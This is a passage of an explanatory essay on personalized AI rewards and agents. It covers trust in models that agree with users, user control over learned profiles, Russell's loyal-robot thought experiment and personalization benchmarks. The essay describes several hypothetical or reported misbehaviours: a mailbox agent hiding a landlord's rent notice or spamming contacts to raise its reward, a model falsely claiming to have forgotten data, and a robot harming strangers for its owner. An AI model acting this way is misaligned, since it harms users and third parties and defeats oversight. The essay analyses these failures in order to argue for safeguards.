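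Participants found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little or no benefit, and introverts rated the introverted model as less trustworthy and competent. Because the researchers assigned the model's opinion at random, the higher ratings are good evidence that agreement itself increases trust. The experiment didn't measure refusals or factual accuracy. But if people trust a model more for agreeing with them, they may be less likely to check its answers when it is wrong.

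### Who sets the limits, and what users can change

For now, the companies mostly set the limits. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and a group from across the company approves them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also asking the public where they disagree with the new version. People outside the company don't make the final decision. In October, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now override it, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

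Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders see and criticize them. Law professor Yuval Shany considers Anthropic's constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. This is partly because it includes things that may be uncomfortable for the company to discuss, such as what he reads as a general precedence of Anthropic's interests over those of users. He also thinks the transparency could have been more meaningful.

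Gârbacea wants open deliberation and procedures for contesting the limits, as in a legal system. These matter most for limits people disagree about. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers have typically aligned models with feedback from fewer than 100 people, who worked under guidelines from a few developers and researchers. A fixed test based on such judgments would impose one group's view on everyone, as a pooled reward model does. This is a small problem for a rule against helping with bioweapons, which almost everybody supports, but a larger one for a rule about which political or religious answers are acceptable.

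Gârbacea proposes that, within the limits, users have the right to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. She also wants them to be able to opt out of personalization and to write preferences that override inferred ones. How useful these rights are depends on how the system stores the profile.

Seeing a profile helps if it is text, but not if it is an unlabeled user vector, so Gârbacea prefers preference models that people can inspect. According to KIberblick, under OpenAI's Spec the model should give full and accurate answers to questions about how it used context. This would be hard with a learned vector, because the policy may be unable to describe the vector's effect.

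Written preferences make correction easier, since the user can overrule the vector without understanding it. For example, someone whose past choices favor comforting answers could write that they want to hear about health risks in full.

Deletion can be incomplete. Removing one choice from a user's record and refitting a few weights takes little work, but that choice may also have helped train the shared features, which continue to affect everyone. A model may also tell the user that it has forgotten something when it hasn't, though OpenAI's Spec forbids this claim unless the model knows it to be true. And a system may infer a deleted fact again from the remaining data, as Mireshghallah's agents did with wealth. To remove such a fact reliably, a user might have to delete the whole profile, including the useful parts.

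## Does an objective fitted to one user narrow or widen what a system pursues?

Rules against harmful answers still leave a system free to do a great deal for its user. How much it tries to do depends partly on its objective, and fitting that objective to one person could give the system either less to pursue or more. People who disagree about this may have different things in mind, because "narrow" can refer to:

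- whose interests count
- which situations the reward scores
- which actions the system chooses from
- how long the system keeps pursuing the objective
- who starts the work, the user or the system

Fitting a reward to one user narrows whose interests count. Developers determine the other four aspects of the system's scope when they decide how to use the reward, so the same reward can be used in a very limited system or a far-reaching one.

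### One reward in two systems

Suppose a user has compared twenty pairs of draft email replies to colleagues and usually picked the friendlier one. A system uses these choices to learn a reward equal to the friendliness of a text, from −2 for hostile to 2 for warm.

A drafting assistant uses this reward when the user asks for a reply to a colleague. It writes two drafts, which score 0.5 and 1.5, and puts the friendlier one on top. If the user finds it gushing, they can pick the other draft or edit it before sending.

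A mailbox agent uses the same reward but can also send, archive, forward and delete messages. To score actions as well as texts, its developer chooses the average reward of the messages in the inbox. The inbox holds five messages with rewards of 2, 1, 1, 0 and −2, the last being a curt notice from the landlord about unpaid rent. Archiving the notice raises the average from 0.4 to 1.0, so the agent archives it. If the developer had instead chosen the total reward of all sent mail, each warm message would have added as many as 2 points, and the agent would have written to everyone in the address book.

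The twenty choices support neither behavior, because the user never compared archiving a message with keeping it, or sending one email with sending a hundred. A sensible developer would catch an error this crude, and a current language model would usually recognize that a rent notice matters. But every agent of this kind needs some rule for converting text scores into action scores, and the user's choices about tone can't determine that rule.

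| | Drafting assistant | Mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests count | The user's | The user's |
| Situations scored | Replies to colleagues | Every message that arrives |
| Actions to choose from | Two drafts | Send, archive, forward, delete or do nothing |
| Duration | Until the user picks a draft | Until someone switches the agent off |
| Who starts | The user | The agent |

A longer list of actions also makes over-optimization more likely. If the reward has an independent 1% chance of badly overrating each option, a pair of drafts includes an overrated one about 2% of the time, while a list of a thousand actions almost always includes several.

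Developers can change each row of the table separately. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) compares benchmarks for AI agents and records separately whether information about the user changes an agent's actions and whether the agent takes the initiative. In one benchmark, agents use stored preferences to choose tools but only respond to requests. In another, agents offer unrequested help that doesn't depend on who the user is.

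### Reasons to expect a narrower system

A per-user reward describes a particular person, who can notice a mistake and correct it. Gârbacea recommends that a system ask when it is unsure what the user wants. Developers can't do this with a pooled reward because the person it describes, whom Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user," doesn't exist.

Gârbacea also argues that averaging contradictory judgments creates false patterns in a reward, and that a policy can learn to exploit them. A per-user reward avoids contradictions between people, but one fitted to twenty choices picks up false patterns by chance, as in the earlier example of a user who seemed to like flattery. This argument therefore doesn't clearly favor shared or per-user rewards.

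A per-user reward also usually has few dimensions, which limits what the system aims for. A vector of eight weights on features of writing can't represent a wish about the user's career or marriage, so the system can't pursue one. But a simple reward leaves out most of what the user cares about, and it doesn't penalize the system for harming those things. The tone reward has only one dimension, and it led the mailbox agent to hide a rent notice.

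*Ambitious vs. Narrow Value Learning*, by Paul Christiano, describes two extremes for an AI system that learns what someone wants. An ambitious system learns the person's preferences about the very long term. It could keep pursuing their goals after their death, and might spend months or years on subgoals they would never have chosen. A narrow system learns what the person is trying to do at the moment, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It may fix what the person would recognize as errors, but it doesn't replace their short-term goals with very different ones.

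Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and the system would also have to answer questions about technologies nobody has foreseen. The narrow version looks much more tractable, but it may not be enough. A sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans.

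Christiano still thinks narrow learning can achieve more than it first appears to. People's immediate goals include staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources and understanding what they want. A system could learn these goals and pursue them well without resolving any deep question about values. It could also help people reason with fewer mistakes, and people with good assistants could make sophisticated plans of their own. Christiano expects that effective narrow learning would make even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, but adds that the relationship is not well understood.

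This defense allows a wide range of actions, since a system that uses "all of its ingenuity" to gain resources for its user could do almost anything. Christiano's system is narrow in its goals and in how far ahead it looks for the user. The appointment example also depends on the system learning that the user doesn't want to inconvenience anyone, which the user's choices about tone wouldn't reveal.

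Some researchers use "narrow value learning" for any method that produces the behavior people want in a limited domain and isn't expected to work elsewhere. A program that copies how a user files email qualifies, even if it has no explicit representation of the user's preferences. A domain can be as small as someone's taste in food or as large as their life goals. On this definition, ranking replies to colleagues with the tone reward is narrow value learning, but running a mailbox with it isn't, because there is no reason to expect good behavior there.

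### Reasons to expect a wider one

An instruction usually has an end point, such as sending the reply that the user asked for, whereas a system pursuing a reward can keep going because some other arrangement of the mailbox will nearly always score higher. The reward also ranks outcomes that the user has never thought about, and the system can look for a higher score when nobody has asked for anything.

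Users often want a system to fill gaps in this way. Someone who says "deal with my inbox" relies on the system to know which messages matter to them. But the system may fill the gaps with preferences the person expressed for another purpose.

*Jagarin* (2026) presents a design for a phone assistant that filters marketing email. The user gives companies a separate email address that belongs to the agent. From receipts sent there, the agent learns what the user buys, from whom and at what price, and uses this profile to score marketing email. It archives low-scoring offers without telling the user.

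People buy products because they want them, not to teach a system which emails to hide. The profile could also reinforce itself. Purchases count for less as they age, and a hidden offer can't lead to a new purchase, so a category that falls below the threshold may stay there until the user buys something in it another way. But the separate address keeps the agent away from personal mail, so it wouldn't hide a landlord's notice. The design gives the agent more initiative and more actions but limits the situations in which it can use them.

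An agent that can read a user's mailbox may not need a record of their choices to learn their traits. In Mireshghallah's experiments with shopping agents, each invented user had an inbox of ten emails, with details in two emails implying each of five traits. The subject lines were the same for users at the high and low ends of a trait, so an agent could learn the difference only by opening the messages. Real emails contain similar details, written for friends and companies, and an agent could use them to decide how much of someone's money to spend.

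### A machine loyal to one owner

Even a system that understood its user perfectly could harm other people. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, imagines a robot called Robbie that considers only the preferences of its owner, Harriet. Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner and arranged to meet the secretary-general at the same time, so Robbie has the secretary-general's plane delayed.

If Harriet cares about other people, her robot Robbie won't delay planes or steal money for her, because her preferences include their welfare. If she doesn't care, nothing in Robbie's objective rules out such acts. Making Harriet legally liable would only give Robbie a reason to avoid detection. Laws against particular acts would leave loopholes, so Robbie might cut in line at the supermarket, or walk past someone having a heart attack to keep Harriet's ice cream from melting. Russell suggests that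 people mostly don't exploit such loopholes because they understand the moral principles behind the law or aren't clever enough to find them.

Russell concludes that the machine must also consider other people's preferences. But a machine that gives everyone's preferences equal weight would neglect its owner whenever others need help more. In his example, Harriet comes home hungry, and her robot, Robbie, tells her it is leaving for Somalia, where people need help more urgently. Nobody would buy a robot that did this, so Russell accepts that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet.

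A simple model in the book shows how much depends on the owner's character. Alice's well-being is A and Bob's is B, and each may also care about the other:

Alice's utility = A + c × B

Bob's utility = B + k × A

A machine loyal to Alice maximizes her utility alone, so Bob's well-being counts only as much as she cares about it. If c is zero, it counts for nothing. A machine that serves both of them maximizes the sum:

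(1 + k) × A + (1 + c) × B

Bob's well-being now has a weight of 1 even if Alice is indifferent to him. But if Bob cares about Alice with k at 0.5 and she doesn't care about him, her well-being has a weight of 1.5 and his has a weight of 1, so, oddly, the kinder person gets less. Russell points out that Bob wouldn't object in this model, because he is happy for her.

Malice causes more trouble. If Alice enjoys Bob's suffering and c is −2, his weight in the sum is −1, and even the shared machine would try to hurt him. Russell, following the economist John Harsanyi, thinks machines should ignore such preferences. Envy and pride are harder to ignore because they can be difficult to separate from caring and may matter for people's self-esteem.

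In Russell's story, Robbie has a good model of Harriet's preferences, including how much she cares about others. A per-user reward learned from twenty choices about tone contains no such information. It gives strangers a weight of zero even if the user is generous, so the agent could act as if the user were indifferent to them.

Robin Hanson's review *Russell's Human Compatible* raises two objections. The first is that under Russell's compromise, Robbie may still have a reason to steal or cut in line for Harriet if it gives her any more weight than other people. This is true, but the size of the extra weight matters. If Harriet counts twice as much as a stranger, Robbie would take something from the stranger only when she gains more than half of what the stranger loses, which rules out many such acts but not all.

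Hanson also objects that Russell seems to imagine a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, the other robots would watch for cheating and coordinate to discourage it. Smart robot servants would then cause no more trouble than smart human servants do.

Email already works somewhat like this. If the mailbox agent writes to everyone in the address book, the recipients' spam filters may start blocking the user's messages. Such policing works less well when each victim loses very little. An unwanted email that takes a thousand people ten seconds each to deal with wastes almost three hours, but no recipient has much reason to complain. Filters that pool reports can add up these small losses, but they can't detect harm that victims never notice. People without a capable system of their own would also have less protection. Hanson's reply is therefore strongest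 where robots are widespread and similar in ability, and where their actions are visible.

### When a learned profile drives actions

Experiments with agents are most informative about whether the user or the agent starts the work. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use a person's history to act for them, with or without being asked. The benchmark, from researchers at Meta, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, has 200 users, each with a month of activity on Instagram, Facebook, Threads, a chatbot, a companion chatbot and a calendar. The histories started from more than a million real social media events, and GPT-5.5 filled in the personalities, messages and plans.

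Agents often did well when users asked for something specific. The eight setups scored 59% to 78% on replying to a friend's message in the user's style, and 68% to 84% on adapting a post for another app. They did worse when a request required a lot of searching, such as summarizing an inbox of direct messages, where scores ranged from 22% to 65%.

In other tasks, the agent received no request and had to inspect the user's data to decide whether anything justified a message. For example, a user might ask the chatbot about a train to Newark when their calendar shows a flight from New York's JFK airport. At other times, the agent should have stayed silent because nothing needed attention or the only news was a painful private event.

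| Task without a request | GPT-5.5, four setups | Gemini 3.5 Flash, two setups | Claude models, two setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a close friend's unanswered message | 32–44% | 54–56% | 53–55% |
| Warn of a likely mistake | 10–13% | 8–10% | 8–10% |
| Stay silent about a sensitive event | 32–50% | 61–64% | 48–61% |
| Stay silent when nothing needs attention | 43–48% | 81–85% | 79–89% |

An agent that never spoke would get perfect scores on the last two tasks, so high scores there don't prove good judgment. But GPT-5.5, which scored lower at staying silent, was only slightly better at warning of mistakes and was worse at mentioning friends' messages. Detailed knowledge of a user evidently isn't enough for a model to judge when to interrupt them.

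Jiang and colleagues also used the benchmark to test whether models kept using short-term preferences after they had expired, such as an interest in cruises after the user had stopped planning one. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated preference in 26% of cases when it kept a running written summary of the user, and in 51% when it retrieved separate stored facts. Coding agents that searched the records themselves relied on it in 37% to 40% of cases. The system therefore had to judge whether a fact still applied, as well as find it.

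No real user judged the interruptions, so these scores depend on the designers' view of when a message is welcome. To protect privacy, each "user" in the source data was drawn from a pool of about ten people with similar interests, so the histories aren't quite those of individuals either. A real person's tastes might be more consistent, and so easier to learn, or they might be odder.

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines similar decisions inside phone apps. It gave agents an emulated Android phone and a log of a simulated user's past actions. The agents could ask the user questions but couldn't see the user's detailed profile. The best of 11 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 81% of fully specified tasks but only 44% of tasks that depended on the user's preferences, such as "order lunch for me today".

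Sonnet rarely got the preferences themselves wrong. Of its 48 failures on these tasks, Chen and colleagues attributed one to misidentifying a preference, 13 to satisfying only some of the preferences, and 32 to not asking enough. Of its 20 failures on tasks without an instruction, 12 were actions that the situation didn't justify and four were missed chances to help. These are small numbers from one model, but deciding when to ask or act seems to be a bigger problem than misreading the user's preferences. After the user had refused an offer, the best model stopped 83% of the time.

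*iPrefBench* (2026) is a test on simulated iPhones that centers on the same decision. The agent can infer some missing details from the user's history, but only the user knows the others. Seven leading agents were much better at carrying out tasks than at personalizing them.

The agents in these benchmarks work mainly from records of the user's past activity. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built a desktop assistant, Coco, that also learns from the user's reactions to its offers of help. Coco watches the screen and repeatedly decides whether to make an offer. The system treats that decision as correct if the user accepts the offer and as a mistake if the user dismisses it.

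Learning only from these reactions would push Coco toward silence, because users can't dismiss an offer it never makes. Shao and colleagues therefore added another signal. Coco's model looks back for moments when the user got stuck, repeated an operation or asked an AI for help. If Coco had stayed silent just before, the system counts that silence as a mistake. So the developers' choice of signals determines whether learning from one person makes the assistant quieter or more forward.

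Ten people used Coco for a week. Its average F1 score, which combines how many of its offers were welcome with how many needs it caught, rose from 0.20 to 0.52. On the first day, six participants received no suggestion they found helpful, but all six received helpful ones later. The study counted a missed need only when someone explicitly asked for help, so it probably overlooked many. It also had no comparison group using a version that didn't adapt.

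In a larger test with simulated users, more initiative also led to more false alarms. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, adapting the instructions raised the share of needs the system caught from 17% to 49%. The false-alarm rate for this model rose fivefold, from 5% to 25%, though Shao and colleagues describe the increase in false alarms as slight. The benefit also depended on the user. The F1 score rose from 0.14 to 0.81 for a simulated user who was eager for help, but stayed at 0.39 for one who preferred to learn by working alone and wanted help only when stuck.

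As it learned, Coco took more initiative but also became more selective about when to help. One of the researchers examined the rules it had learned from a week of their own work. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" as a chance to help. By the fifth, it helped when the researcher was filling in the missing text but stayed silent when they were scrolling through the document.

Russell's worry about harm to other people remains mostly untested. *PersonaMem-v3* tests whether an agent handles friends and private details appropriately, but it doesn't measure how much a user's gain harms anyone else. A simple experiment could test both this worry and the effect of giving the system more actions to choose from. Researchers would learn one reward from a user's choices about email, then use it to rank two drafts, to choose among five mailbox actions, and to choose among all available mailbox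 actions. The user and the email recipients would rate the results separately. If Russell is right, the recipients' ratings should fall as the number of available actions grows, even if the user's ratings do not fall.

### Ranking or acting, expiry and asking

The safest use of a per-user reward is to rank options for the user to review before the system acts. This is less convenient because the user has to look at every decision. A compromise is to let the system act alone when the user can easily undo the result, as with labeling an email, and to require approval for sending or deleting one.

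Developers can also change what the reward scores. The mailbox agent scored the state of the inbox after each action. An approval-directed agent, one of the approaches Christiano mentions, instead takes the action it predicts the user would rate highest after thinking it over. Few people would approve of hiding a rent notice, even if the rest of the inbox looked pleasant. But this design needs data on what the user thinks of actions, so the twenty choices about tone still wouldn't be enough.

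Letting learned preferences expire limits how long a system pursues them. *ADEPTS* (2025), a framework for designing agents, distinguishes preferences set in advance from those an agent learns and uses within a single session. For example, an agent might notice that a shopper sorts items by price, then sort later searches the same way until the session ends. This rule is easy to understand, but it discards lasting preferences along with temporary ones.

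Of the 1,554 interests tracked in the *PersonaMem-v3* data, 77% kept recurring over the month, 13% faded, 8% were new and growing, and about 1% were brief bursts. Deleting everything after a week would lose much useful information, while keeping everything would preserve interests that had faded. A better rule would tie each preference to its purpose, so that a preference for hotels near the beach would expire when the trip ended.

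An expiry date cannot determine how much weight a person's earlier values deserve. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a rational choice should combine the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. A system that followed this proposal would need a weight for each self, which the user's recorded choices don't provide.

Asking limits initiative. Suppose an action is worth 1 to the user if they want it and costs them h if they don't, and a question costs them a in time and annoyance. If the system thinks that the user wants the action with probability p, the expected values are:

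- act without asking: p − h × (1 − p)
- ask, and act only if the user agrees: p − a
- do nothing: 0

If the penalty for asking the user (a) is 0.1 and the penalty for taking an unwanted action (h) is 1, the system should ask whenever the probability that the user wants the action (p) is between 10% and 90%. For deleting a message that the user can't recover, h might be 10, which raises the upper limit to 99%. A per-user reward might help estimate p, but the developer or the user has to supply a and h.

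Some questions are worth asking the user because no stored profile could contain the answer. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) includes preferences that depend on facts the agent can't see, such as who is joining the user for dinner. Other questions are worth asking because the answer can help in a later session, and *Ask Now, Use Later* tests whether agents ask them. But asking more questions isn't enough. In *KnowU-Bench*, Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many questions per task as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and completed fewer of the tasks that depended on preferences.

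In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They are designed to start out uncertain about what those preferences are and to learn about them from human behavior. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask and to accept correction, since the person may have information it lacks.

A system's reason to ask the user disappears as the system becomes confident, whether or not it is right. The mailbox agent could become very sure of a mistaken reward after a hundred similar choices, and stop asking just when the user most needed to be asked. A developer can guard against this by requiring approval for actions that can't be undone, however confident the system is.
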